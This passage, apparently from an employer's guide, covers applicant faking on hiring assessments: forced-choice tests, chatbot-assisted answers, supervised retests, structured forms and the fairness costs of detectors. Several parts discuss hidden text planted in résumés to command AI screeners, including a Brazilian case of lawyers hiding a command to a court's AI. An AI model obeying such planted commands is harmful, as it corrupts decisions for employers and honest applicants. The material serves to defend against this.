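Warnings rely on applicants to comply, but an employer can also redesign the assessment so that faking helps them less. Psychologists have tried this mostly with personality questionnaires, which about 80% of the Fortune 500 use, according to Fortune (2025). Their main redesign is the forced-choice format, which makes people choose between statements that sound equally good.

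### How a forced-choice item works

On an ordinary questionnaire, people rate one statement at a time, so a bookkeeper who wants the job can strongly agree with every flattering one. A forced-choice questionnaire presents statements in groups. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2012), in *How IRT Can Solve Problems of Ipsative Data in Forced-Choice Questionnaires*, use a group much like this one as an example:

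- A: I find it easy to unwind
- B: I am careful over detail
- C: I like being part of a team
- D: I expect a lot of myself

In a forced-choice test, a bookkeeper applying for a job sees four statements that all sound good and picks the one most like her and the one least like her, so she can't claim them all. Test developers match the statements by asking raters how desirable each one sounds and grouping those with similar ratings.

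Each statement measures a different trait. In simple scoring, the statement the applicant picks as most like her adds 2 points to its trait, the one she picks as least like her adds 0, and the other two add 1 each. The table shows the true trait levels, from 1 to 10, and the points of three bookkeepers who answer honestly.

| Bookkeeper | Relaxed (A) | Careful (B) | Sociable (C) | High standards (D) |
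|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 6 (1 point) | 9 (2 points) | 5 (0 points) | 7 (1 point) |
| Eli | 2 (1 point) | 5 (2 points) | 1 (0 points) | 3 (1 point) |
| Farah | 5 (1 point) | 7 (1 point) | 4 (0 points) | 8 (2 points) |

Dana and Eli receive identical scores, although Dana is stronger on every trait. Farah is more careful than Eli but scores lower on carefulness, because her high standards are an even stronger trait. Simple scores therefore show which traits are strongest within one person, but an employer can't use them to compare people. Adding more groups of statements doesn't solve this, because everyone gets four points from every group and ends up with the same total.

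The fixed total also distorts validity. If carefulness scores rise with job performance, scores for at least one other trait must fall as performance rises, even if that trait does no harm at work.

### Scoring that allows comparison between people

Model-based scoring treats each answer as a set of comparisons. Ranking four statements takes six comparisons (A with B, A with C and so on), and picking the most and least fitting statements settles five of them. According to a theory that the psychologist Louis Thurstone published in 1927, each statement has a certain strength for a person, and the person picks the stronger one. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares linked that strength to personality traits. In a simplified version of their model, the probability that someone prefers statement 1 to statement 2 is

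P = Φ[(λ₁*a* − λ₂*b*) / √(2 − λ₁² − λ₂²)]

Here *a* and *b* are the person's levels of the two traits, in standard deviations from the average. Each λ, from 0 to 1, measures how closely a statement reflects its trait. Φ uses the bell curve to turn the result into a probability. The full model also allows for some statements being more popular than others.

Suppose "I am careful over detail" reflects its trait closely (0.8) and "I find it easy to unwind" reflects its trait loosely (0.4). Someone one standard deviation above average on both traits will prefer the statement about detail 64% of the time, while someone one standard deviation below average on both will prefer it 36% of the time. Simple scoring would not distinguish these two people if they ranked their traits in the same order, but over many groups of statements their choices differ enough for a computer to estimate both trait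 levels.

This works only because the two statements differ in how closely they reflect their traits. If both values were 0.8, each person would choose the statement about detail half the time, and the answers would not show who is higher overall. Test developers can get much more information by pairing a positive statement with a negative one, such as "I am careful over detail" with "I get tense easily". But an applicant can then see which answer the employer wants, which defeats the purpose of the format.

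### How much faking the format prevents

*Does Forcing Reduce Faking?* (Cao and Drasgow, 2019) pooled studies that compared forced-choice test scores from low-stakes settings with scores from people who were applying for a job or pretending to. On average, the real and pretend applicants scored only 0.06 standard deviations higher. Tests resisted faking best when developers had balanced the statements for desirability and used scoring that allows comparison between people.

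The 0.06 figure is probably too optimistic. Under simple scoring, a person can raise one trait only by lowering another, so the average inflation across all traits is zero however much people fake. Employers usually care about a few traits, and Cao and Drasgow found more inflation on those that mattered for the job. Also, more than 120,000 of the people in their analysis came from a single study. Its low-stakes group took the test alongside a real selection process and weren't told the test was only for research, so they may have been faking too.

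A 2021 meta-analysis raised that objection and pooled 82 samples with 106,266 people. Real applicants scored 0.35 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.21 lower on openness, while the other three traits hardly changed. The increase in conscientiousness was about three-fifths of the 0.59 that applicants add on ordinary questionnaires.

The results also depended on the scoring method and the setting. Some tests give everyone the same total score, as in the example above, while others constrain the total only partly. The table shows how much conscientiousness scores rose.

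| Setting | Fixed total | Partly fixed total |
|---|---|---|
| The same people answered honestly and then faked | 1.08 | 0.41 |
| Separate groups answered honestly or faked | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Real applicants | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The researchers concluded that tests with a partly fixed total resist faking best. For conscientiousness, only the top row supports this, and its figure for a fixed total comes from six small samples totaling 366 people. The other two rows show the opposite. The conclusion is too weakly supported for an employer to rely on when choosing between the two kinds of test.

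Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, made a fairer comparison by including only studies that gave matched forced-choice and ordinary rating versions of a test. Faking raised forced-choice scores by 0.41 standard deviations and ordinary ratings by 0.75. On the traits that the situation made desirable, the increases were 0.61 and 0.99. Forced choice therefore removes somewhat less than half of the faking overall, and about 40% on the traits that applicants have most reason to fake.

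Reducing faking does not necessarily lead to better hires. Speer and colleagues found that forced-choice and ordinary rating formats predicted performance about equally well overall, but forced choice did better when people were faking. In an experiment by Huber and colleagues, forced choice was harder to fake but did not predict performance better. HumRRO, the research organization where Huber works, reports that people who faked the forced-choice version mainly raised their scores on scales clearly relevant to employment, such as drive and composure, whereas on ordinary ratings they raised nearly all their scores.

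### What the format costs

Forced-choice scores are often imprecise. Schulte, Holling and Bürkner (2020), in *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?*, simulated questionnaires with 5 to 30 traits. The most realistic simulations used statements about as closely tied to their traits as those in a widely used personality test. Some questionnaires mixed positive and negative statements, and others used only positive ones, which protect better against faking. With only positive statements, even the most precise realistic simulation, with 30 traits and 1,000 respondents, had a margin of error of 0.90 standard deviations in either direction for an average person. A bookkeeper of average conscientiousness could therefore score anywhere from the 18th to the 82nd percentile.

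Simple scoring was worse, with a margin of 1.31. But model-based scoring isn't always better with real people. Schulte and colleagues cite a study in which simple scores from a questionnaire correlated at 0.38 with job performance, while model-based scores from the same questionnaire didn't correlate with it at all.

Measuring more traits makes the scores more precise, because each trait is then compared with many others. Bürkner, Schulte and Holling (2019) advise using model-based scoring in high-stakes testing only if the test measures many traits. This makes the test longer. If each trait appears in nine groups of three statements, a test of five traits has 15 groups and a test of 30 traits has 90. An employer who cares about two traits therefore has to ask applicants about many others.

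The questions are also harder to answer. Schulte and colleagues describe a study in which 76% of participants had no difficulty keeping three statements in mind at once, so about a quarter may have had some. Participants also found it harder to express their real views with these questions than on a rating scale.

The statements are also hard to match because their appeal depends on the job. "I am careful over detail" and "I like being part of a team" may sound equally good in general, but applicants for a bookkeeping job can guess which one the employer prefers. A developer would have to match the statements separately for each type of job.

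### Does forced choice survive chatbots?

Phillips and Robie report that GPT-4 gave more ideal answers than 99.6% of students on an easily faked test and 91.8% on a forced-choice test. The forced-choice format made faking harder, but an applicant who copied GPT-4's answers would still rank in the top tenth of students.

A follow-up with 655 business students compared the formats for measures of conscientiousness and integrity. Akhtar (2026) reports in *Can Candidates Use AI to Cheat on Assessments, and Does It Matter?* that ChatGPT models again outscored the students and that the forced-choice version was more resistant to gaming. Akhtar runs Deeper Signals, which sells forced-choice assessments. Hogrefe adds that the models had more trouble with the integrity measure, which it attributes to gaps in what they had learned.

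*Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models. The researchers tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families, and had each one play 50 invented people with known personalities. Each model responded to the same 60 statements in two formats, and in each format it answered once honestly and once to make the best possible impression. In one format it rated each statement separately. In the other it compared the statements in 30 pairs, which the researchers had matched for desirability to within 0.18 points on a nine-point scale.

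When the models rated statements separately, faking significantly shifted all 45 scores (five traits for each of nine models) toward the desirable end. With matched pairs, it significantly shifted only four. The pairs measured the invented personalities somewhat less accurately, although the models gave half as many answers in that format.

Okada and colleagues studied the models' own tendencies, not job applicants. They told the models to look good in general, whereas an applicant for a bookkeeping job would paste in the advertisement and ask which answers suit the role. Statements that are equally admirable in general can then differ in how well they fit the job. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both rated the statements for desirability and took the test, so the pairs were especially well balanced for those two models. The experiment shows that careful matching works against a general instruction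 to look good, but it probably overstates the protection against applicants who tell the chatbot which job they want.

### What happened to real applicants' scores

If chatbots were helping many applicants, average test scores should have risen after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *Testing After ChatGPT* (Dabdoub and Pool, 2026) looked for such a rise in two cognitive tests and one personality test. According to Akhtar, the data cover more than a million applicants in the 27 months before and after the release. The changes were close to zero and went in different directions. Younger applicants, who use chatbots more, didn't gain either.

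Akhtar reports Dabdoub and Pool's explanation that copying the questions into a chatbot takes too much time. The cognitive test had a time limit, and the personality test showed one item at a time. Evidence from universities fits this explanation. Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* describes a study of more than 500,000 students at a Texas university, in which the share of A grades in courses exposed to AI rose by 13 percentage points from its 2022 level. The rise came from writing and coding homework, which students have plenty of time to do with a chatbot, and in-person exams showed no comparable rise.

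Another reason may be that few applicants used generative AI. In *Candidate Generative AI Use in Pre‐Hire Employment Assessments*, a 2026 pair of studies, fewer than 3% of 5,675 applicants in 2024 admitted using it during an employment test, although up to 19% reported using it together with tools such as search engines. Reported use had risen by 2025. The true rate was probably higher, because applicants have reason to hide cheating. Those who used AI didn't have systematically better job-fit scores.

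Other evidence is weaker. Acuity Insights' *Does ChatGPT Have Any Impact on Casper?* reports that scores on Casper, the company's own test with written answers, fell slightly over time after ChatGPT's release. The data cover 107,805 applicants but end in May 2023, when many people had barely tried a chatbot. Applicants who took the test later may also have differed from those who took it earlier.

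Average scores stayed flat up to early 2025, when Dabdoub and Pool's data end, so employers don't need to raise their pass marks or discard their tests because of what happened in that period. But chatbot users could still be overrepresented among the top scorers. Suppose 3% of applicants use a chatbot and each gains a full standard deviation. The average rises by only 0.03 standard deviations, but if the employer passes the top 5%, chatbot users take about 14% of the places.

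An employer can check this by counting how many applicants each month score above the level that only 5% of applicants reached before ChatGPT. It should keep checking, because AI agents can now fill in a test without the applicant copying anything.

### Retesting finalists under supervision

An employer can let everyone take a test at home and then retest the finalists in a room where nobody can use a chatbot. A lower second score is hard to interpret, because people who reach the top of a list usually had some luck the first time, so some drop is normal.

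Suppose two sittings of a test correlate at 0.8 among honest applicants, and a finalist scored two standard deviations above average at home. If she was honest, her expected second score is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Honest finalists' second scores vary around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6, so only 5% of those with her first score would fall below about 0.61. A drop from 2 to 1.2 would not be unusual for an honest finalist, even though it looks bad.

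An employer who ignored luck would set the limit too low. It would compare the drop with the usual difference between two sittings, which has a standard deviation of √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.63, and treat any drop of more than 1.04 as suspicious. That rule would flag about 14% of honest finalists who had scored as high as she did, nearly three times as many as intended.

Even the correct limit misses most cheating. If a chatbot added a full standard deviation to an applicant's first score of 2, the expected second score is 0.8, and the applicant will score below the limit of 0.61 only about 38% of the time. There is also a 40% chance that at least one of ten honest finalists will score below the limit.

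If an employer ranks finalists only by their supervised retest scores, it doesn't need to work out who cheated on the first test or accuse anyone. The retest can't bring back honest applicants who lost their place on the shortlist to chatbot users, so the employer should retest more people than it would normally interview.

Supervision works best for tests of ability or knowledge. Supervising a personality test keeps applicants from using a chatbot, but they can still fake their answers on their own.

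### Interviews, work samples and checkable questions

Hogrefe recommends structured interviews and reference checks when test results look doubtful, though it gives no figures on how well they work against AI. In a structured interview, every applicant answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewer scores the answers with a prepared guide. This makes answers comparable, but applicants who learn the questions in advance can rehearse chatbot-written answers. Follow-up questions are harder to rehearse for. An interviewer can ask a bookkeeper who claims to have found a billing error how she noticed it, whom she told and what happened to the payment.

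Applicants may get help from a chatbot during a remote interview. Xobin, which sells software for supervising tests, describes an experiment by the interview-practice company interviewing.io in which none of 37 experienced interviewers noticed that candidates were using ChatGPT in coding interviews. If each interviewer met one such candidate, the true detection rate could still be as high as about 8%. The account is second-hand and Xobin has a commercial interest, but it is a good reason not to rely on interviewers' instincts. Holding at least the final interview in person is a simple precaution.

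A work sample asks an applicant to do a small piece of the job. An employer could give a bookkeeping applicant ten invoices, three of them with errors, and half an hour to find the problems. If she does this at home, another person or an AI tool could help her. Supervising her solves that problem, and asking her to explain one of her decisions shows whether she understands the work.

Some employers may want to allow AI in the work sample because their staff use it every day. Akhtar quotes a colleague who asks whether an applicant who solves a hard problem with AI has cheated or shown a useful skill. The answer depends on what the employer wants to measure. If all applicants may use the same tool, the employer learns who can direct it and catch its mistakes, but not who could do the work alone.

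Employers can also ask for facts instead of self-descriptions. Hogrefe's example is to ask how many hours of overtime someone worked last month rather than whether they take on extra work. The applicant can still lie, but the lie is specific and a former employer might contradict it.

Employers could also replace the questionnaire with a conversation. Dukanovic and Krpan (2025), in *Comparing chatbots to psychometric tests in hiring*, compared personality scores that an AI chatbot inferred from people's answers with scores from a traditional test, using data from 159 people in the Serbian and Montenegrin regions. The chatbot's scores were less biased toward desirable answers but also less predictive. An employer who chooses a test only because it is harder to fake could end up with one that predicts less well.

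### What carries over to a résumé screener

Forced choice carries over least to résumés, because an applicant decides what goes into one and can claim every skill in the advertisement. An employer could borrow the idea by letting applicants name only the five skills they used most in their last job, so that claiming one skill means leaving out another. But this brings back the problem with simple scoring. An expert with 20 strong skills and a beginner with five weak ones would both list five, and the screener couldn't tell them apart. The limit might discourage keyword stuffing, but the employer would still need to find out how good each applicant is.

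Checkable questions carry over best. Instead of asking a screener to judge free text, an employer can ask for facts in separate fields.

| Claim in free text | Field on the form | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive experience in accounts payable | Months spent processing supplier invoices, and invoices per month | Ask the former manager |
| Certified bookkeeper | Certificate number and issuing body | Ask the issuing body |
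| Advanced Excel user | Three tasks done in Excel in the last job | Short supervised exercise |
| Excellent communicator | No field | Structured interview |

A form like this also blocks most hidden text. A number, a date or a choice from a list can't contain a command to the model, and the screener doesn't need to process the uploaded file. The third field still accepts free text, so the employer should treat it as cautiously as a résumé.

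Structured fields are useful because each answer is narrow enough to check with one phone call. If nobody checks the answers, the employer may get more exaggeration than it would from résumés, because the form shows applicants exactly what the employer is looking for, and choosing "60 months" from a menu is as easy as choosing "24".

Forms also take time to fill in, especially for applicants who have held several jobs. An employer can shorten the work by having software fill in the fields from the visible text of the résumé and asking the applicant to correct and confirm each one, so that nobody is rejected because the software misread a date.

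As with a supervised retest, the employer should shortlist more people than it needs, then check their claims and rank them again. Some applicants rank near the top partly by luck, for example because the screener happened to score their wording highly that day, so a fall in rank after checking does not by itself show that someone lied.

Time limits may have protected the tests in Dabdoub and Pool's data, but they don't apply to résumés, which people write at home with as much time and as many chatbots as they like. An employer that wants that protection has to add a timed stage, such as the invoice exercise.

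Before switching, an employer can run the old screener and the new form side by side for one round of hiring. It can give both the planted-text tests, interview some applicants whom only one of them would have chosen, and later compare how the people it hired perform. Differences in performance only show up across many hires, so a small employer will learn more from the interviews.

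## Counting who is harmed by the countermeasures

Every countermeasure harms some honest applicants. A detector marks some as manipulators, a higher cutoff shuts some out, and a harder test may favor people who are good at tests. An employer can estimate most of these harms with simple arithmetic, but it has to look for them, because the affected applicants rarely find out what happened.

### One honest applicant in 555

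Zhang and colleagues compared their two detectors on 62,029 hireEZ résumés. The rule-based detector made about 683 correct flags and 110 wrong ones. Together, the detectors found about 724 résumés with hidden text, leaving about 61,305 honest ones, so the rule-based detector wrongly flagged about one honest applicant in 555, or 0.18%.

The 110 is an estimate from a sample of 100 files, 40 of which were false flags. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 85 to 137, or between one honest applicant in 720 and one in 450. The count also excludes everyone whose résumé had deliberately hidden text, even if someone else added it. If a résumé service or a recruiter had added the text without telling the applicant in a tenth of the 683 cases, the count would rise by 68.

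False flags also tend to fall on the same people repeatedly, because most came from templates, watermarks and decorative text, which stay in a file until somebody removes them. Suppose 555 honest people each send one résumé to 50 employers that all use this detector. On average, 554 of them never get a flag and one person gets 50. If every employer rejects flagged files automatically, that person gets no interviews and doesn't know why. For each employer, the detector wrongly flags only 0.18% of honest applicants.

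An employer can avoid nearly all of these errors by acting only when both detectors agree.

| When the employer acts | Résumés flagged | Real cases | Honest applicants | Real cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rules flag the file | 793 | 683 | 110 | 41 |
| Both detectors flag it | 517 | 517 | Close to 0 | 207 |
| Either detector flags it | 878 | 724 | 154 | None of the 724 |

"Close to 0" could still mean about 15 people, since reviewers checked only 100 of the 517 files. Requiring both detectors to agree misses 207 of the 724 cases, or 29%. That matters little if the employer removes invisible text from every file before scoring, because those 207 people then avoid punishment but gain no advantage. The slower detector only has to check the 793 files that the rules have already flagged, which would cost about $11 at the prices in the study.

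### Flag rates by group

Zhang and colleagues also compared flag rates across kinds of applicants. The table gives some of the rates for the recent set of résumés, where the average was 1.19%.

| Applicants | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Asia | 1.29% |
| Europe | 1.23% |
| North America | 1.01% |
| Master's degree | 1.26% |
| Bachelor's degree | 1.07% |
| Doctorate | 0.56% |
| 15 to 20 years of experience | 1.40% |
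| More than 20 years of experience | About 0.8% |

Regions and degrees ranked in the same order in the longer set. Entry-level applicants and executives were flagged at above-average rates in both sets, and managers had the lowest rate. The researchers speculate that people starting a career or moving between executive jobs feel more pressure. The figures for doctorates rest on seven flagged résumés in one set and five in the other. The study leaves out Africa, South America, Oceania and applicants whose education ended with high school, because each had fewer than five flagged résumés.

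Zhang and colleagues describe these as differences in who manipulates, and warn employers not to use them to prejudge anyone. But a flag rate counts both people who hid text and people the detector flagged by mistake. If two groups of 10,000 applicants have flag rates of 1.29% and 1.01%, the detector flags 129 people in one and 101 in the other. That gap could come from a difference in how often the groups hide text or in how often the detector wrongly flags them.

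| | Group with 129 flags | Group with 101 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Situation 1: people who hid text | 111 | 83 |
| Situation 1: honest people flagged | 18 | 18 |
| Situation 2: people who hid text | 83 | 83 |
| Situation 2: honest people flagged | 46 | 18 |

In situation 1, the detector is equally likely to flag honest people in both groups, but more people in one group hide text. In situation 2, both groups hide text equally often, but an honest person in one group is about two and a half times as likely to be flagged, perhaps because a résumé template popular in that group's country contains a faint watermark. An employer that looked only at flag rates could mistake situation 2 for evidence that applicants from one region cheat more.

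Telling the situations apart requires error rates for each group, which the study doesn't give. An auditor would have someone check flagged files from each group by hand, without knowing which group each came from. In this example, checking about 95 flagged files per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At these flag rates, that requires roughly 7,000 to 10,000 applications per group. Few employers receive that many, but vendors do, so an employer should ask its vendor for error rates by group before buying a detector.

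### Detectors of AI-written text

A person can settle a disputed flag for hidden text by checking whether the text is there. Flags from software that estimates whether a chatbot wrote a letter can't be checked this way, and that software wrongly flags honest applicants more often than checks for hidden text do.

*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) tested seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors were almost always right about the American essays, but on average they labeled 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. The two sets also differed in topic, source and writers' age, so language background may not explain the whole gap. Turnitin, which sells a detector, later replied that its tool had a significant gap only on texts shorter than 300 words. Many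 cover letters are about that length, and résumé summaries are far shorter.

Those detectors date from the first months of ChatGPT, and the best current ones do much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open-source one on several kinds of writing, including résumés. According to BFI's research brief of the same title (2025), the commercial detector Pangram made almost no errors, while open-source software misclassified up to 78% of human text. All three commercial tools lost accuracy on passages under 50 words, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where the research originated. Most answers on an application form would be that short.

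The research group Epoch AI tested the same three commercial detectors on 495 passages by 99 writers, all from before ChatGPT. The Decoder reports that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. If false flags tend to follow particular writers, as they follow particular résumé templates, then a detector that regularly misjudges up to 3% of writers could still have flagged none of these 99.

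*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compares two versions of the same texts instead of different groups of writers. The researchers ran 13 publicly available detectors on 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native English speakers, each before and after a native speaker edited it. Kim and Park work at a Korean university, and Jeong works at Wordvice, the editing company that supplied the texts. The table shows results for five of the detectors on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which the researchers treat as entirely human-written.

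| Detector | Originals wrongly flagged | Edited versions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Four of the 13 detectors flagged every text or nearly every text, which makes them useless for any writer. The middle rows matter more for fairness. An applicant who pays an editor cuts her risk of a false flag by more than half if the employer uses MAGE but raises it by a quarter if the employer uses Fast-DetectGPT, and she can't know which one it uses. The study included no native writers for comparison and no commercial detectors, so it can't show how much bias remains in the tools employers would probably buy.

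Some people worry that detectors also misjudge autistic writers, whose prose others sometimes describe as formal or repetitive. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector, which flagged 1.9% of posts from autism forums and 1.5% of posts from comparable general forums. When they cut all the posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is statistically clear but small, about four or five extra false flags per 1,000 posts. OpenAI released the detector in 2019 to recognize text from a model much older than today's, and forum membership is only a rough guide to who is autistic. The result is a good reason to test current detectors on autistic writers, but it is weak evidence of what those tests would find.

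How an employer interprets a detector's output can matter as much as which detector it buys. GPTZero labels a text as human, AI or mixed, with a confidence level. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero rarely labeled human essays "AI". False flags rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and accepted low-confidence results. A recruiter who thinks worse of an applicant because of a "mixed, low confidence" result is accepting that higher rate of false flags.

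When AI use is common, a detector can have high precision and still do this harm. Suppose 650 of 1,000 applicants had a chatbot write their letters, and the detector misses 0.7% of those letters and wrongly flags 3.8% of the others. It flags 645 AI users and 13 people who wrote their own letters, so its precision is 98%, compared with 86% for the hidden-text rules. Yet the detector is about 21 times as likely to wrongly flag an applicant who wrote her own letter as the hidden-text rules are to wrongly flag an applicant with a clean file. An employer that allows AI, as most probably should, has no reason to use the detector.

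### Who loses when an employer raises the cutoff

If applicants inflate their scores by a few points, an employer that can't detect the gaming may raise the cutoff for everyone by a few points. Computer scientists call decisions of this kind strategic classification because the people being classified adjust to the rule.

A hypothetical screener scores applicants from 0 to 100, and people whose honest score is 70 or more can do the job. Two groups of 1,000 applicants each have honest scores spread evenly, with ten people from each group at each point. All of them would spend up to five hours improving an application if that got them through. People in the first group gain two points an hour, because they can afford good software or have friends who are recruiters, while people in the second gain one. The first group can therefore add up to 10 points and the second up to 5.

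| Cutoff | Unqualified people passed, first group | Unqualified people passed, second group | Qualified people rejected, second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 75 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 78 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Leaving the cutoff at 70 lets in unqualified people from both groups, twice as many from the first. At 75, the employer makes no errors in the second group, but 50 unqualified people from the first group still get through. At 80, it makes no errors in the first group but rejects 50 qualified people from the second. Every cutoff from 75 to 80 produces 50 errors, and the choice of cutoff only determines who benefits or suffers from them.

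*The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) proves that this result holds generally. Whenever gaming is harder for one group and the employer must apply one rule to everybody, the only errors its best rule makes are passing unqualified people from the group that games more easily and rejecting qualified people from the other group. The employer could avoid both errors by setting a separate cutoff for each group, but the law often forbids that.

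Many employers have a fixed number of places to fill, so they don't choose a cutoff. With 600 places and no gaming, each group would get 300. Once everyone who can benefit from gaming does it, the cutoff settles at 77.5 without any decision by the company. The first group then gets 325 places and the second gets 275, so 25 qualified people lose their places to 25 unqualified ones.

Hu and colleagues show that helping the second group can backfire. Suppose the employer sets its cutoff at 75 because it particularly dislikes rejecting qualified people, then gives the second group a free writing tool that lets them add 8 points in five hours. A cutoff of 75 now lets in unqualified people from that group too, so the employer raises it to 78. Members of the second group still need an honest score of 70, so none of them gains a place, and most of those near the cutoff spend longer on their applications.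 Someone with an honest score of 74 now needs two and a half hours instead of one. The first group also has to spend more time, and 30 of its members lose their places. Only the employer gains. The two-ticket scheme, in which the employer's own AI rewrites every résumé, avoids this problem in the proofs of Cohen and colleagues because they assume that the cutoff stays the same.

Countermeasures also burden the qualified people who are accepted. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average cost a qualified person must bear to be accepted. They prove that this burden always rises when an institution becomes more accurate by accounting for gaming. In the example, a cutoff of 75 requires an average of 12.5 minutes from qualified people in the first group and 25 minutes from those in the second. Raising the cutoff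 to 80 increases these averages to 50 and 100 minutes, which widens the gap between the groups from 12.5 minutes to 50.

Equally qualified people in different groups can also start with different scores. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer that counts grammatical errors in applications, on the theory that careless people make more of them. Non-native speakers also make errors for reasons other than carelessness, so they score lower than equally careful native speakers, and a higher cutoff hurts them more. The researchers found the same pattern in about 300,000 American credit scores. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so a stricter threshold widened the gap in how hard it was for them to qualify.

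These models assume that applicants know the rule and respond to it perfectly. Real applicants guess, and many waste hours on changes that do nothing. But some groups may have better information about the screener than others, so ignorance doesn't necessarily make the outcome fairer. The practical lesson is to remove the effect of gaming where possible and to be slow to raise the cutoff. Deleting invisible text affects only the applicants who gained points from it, while a higher cutoff also hurts those who gained none.

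### Harder tests may favor sharper fakers

Faking a personality test takes some skill, since the applicant has to work out what the employer wants. Schilling, Becker and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between cognitive ability and personality scores*, tested whether people with higher cognitive ability benefit more from faking. They pooled 66 studies of 46,265 people and compared how strongly ability correlated with personality scores when people were applying for something, or pretending to, and when nothing was at stake.

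| Trait | Nothing at stake | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Emotional stability | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Extraversion | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Agreeableness | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Openness | 0.16 | 0.26 |

Clever people aren't more conscientious on average, but they score as more conscientious when a job depends on it. The study measured this pattern, and faking is an inference from it. The effect was much weaker among real applicants than in laboratories. The correlation between intelligence and conscientiousness scores was 0.08 in the field and 0.25 in the lab. These correlations are corrected for measurement error, so the ones an employer sees would be smaller.

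If ability and conscientiousness scores correlate at 0.08 and an employer takes the top tenth on conscientiousness, someone one standard deviation above average in ability has about an 11.5% chance of being selected, a modest advantage over the roughly 8.5% chance for someone one standard deviation below. On forced-choice tests, the correlation was 0.31, which would make those chances about 15% and 5%. The forced-choice estimate comes from only seven samples and 1,375 people, and for emotional stability the correlation was lower in this format. Still, a countermeasure that makes faking harder may leave the remaining gains to the people who are best at faking.

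An employer that wants clever staff may not mind if a score labeled conscientiousness partly reflects ability. But it would do better to test ability openly, with a test whose validity and effect on different groups it can check.

### What the law asks for

The law on automated screening is changing quickly, so an employer should have a lawyer confirm the current rules. The dates below show when a rule took effect or an event occurred.

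The main US federal statutes are older than AI screening. They neither forbid automatic rejection nor require employers to disclose it, but they apply to software as to any other way of choosing staff. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, a practice that excludes a disproportionate share of people of one race, sex, religion or national origin is unlawful unless it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, an applicant can win by showing that the employer refused an equally good alternative that does less harm. An applicant rejected after being wrongly flagged might argue that deleting the hidden text was such an alternative.

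In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. The order didn't change the statute, and applicants can still sue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed a collective action to proceed on the claim that Workday's screening software disadvantaged applicants over 40, so vendors may face claims as well as employers.

The usual statistical test is poor at detecting the harms in this section. Under a rule of thumb adopted in 1978, federal agencies suspect unequal impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of another's. If an employer rejected everyone with a hidden-text flag, and two groups had flag rates of 1.29% and 1.01%, they would pass that stage at rates of 98.71% and 98.99%. The ratio of those rates is 0.997, well above the four-fifths threshold, and it would be the same even if most of the flags in one group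 were false.

The Americans with Disabilities Act doesn't depend on such statistics. It forbids selection criteria that screen out a person because of a disability unless the criteria are job-related and necessary, and it requires reasonable accommodation. An employer that rejects applicants based on an AI-text detector could have trouble defending itself against an autistic applicant whose own writing the detector flagged.

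New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment in hiring. An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The audit compares how often applicants are selected or scored highly, so it has the same limitation as the four-fifths rule. It makes these comparisons by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The city defines covered tools narrowly, so the law may not apply to an employer whose recruiters give real weight to other evidence.

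In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation generally bars software from making decisions alone when they significantly affect a person, and its preamble gives online recruiting without human involvement as an example. Where an exception applies, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an AI screener if recruiters follow its rankings without question.

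The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that filters job applications as high-risk. It requires employers to assign competent people to oversee the software, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that they are using it. The Act as adopted applied these duties from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest and rewording the data protection rule on automated decisions.

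### What to do with a flagged application

Lawyers who advise employers on hidden text agree that software shouldn't reject anyone by itself. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* calls meaningful human review the most important safeguard, and Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don't know about prompt injection yet, you need to* tells employers to preserve the evidence and logs when they find a hidden instruction. Mintz also describes a Brazilian court that fined two lawyers for hiding a command to the court's AI in a petition. Lawyers are responsible for what they file, and the court could reasonably assume that these two knew what was in the petition, but an applicant who used a free template may not have known that it contained hidden text.

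The following procedure treats a flag as a question about the file until a person has answered it.

1. **Rescore everyone on visible text.** Delete everything a person can't see from all the files, and run the whole pool again. If the screener ranks résumés side by side, one planted command may have pushed other applicants down, so rescoring only the flagged file isn't enough.
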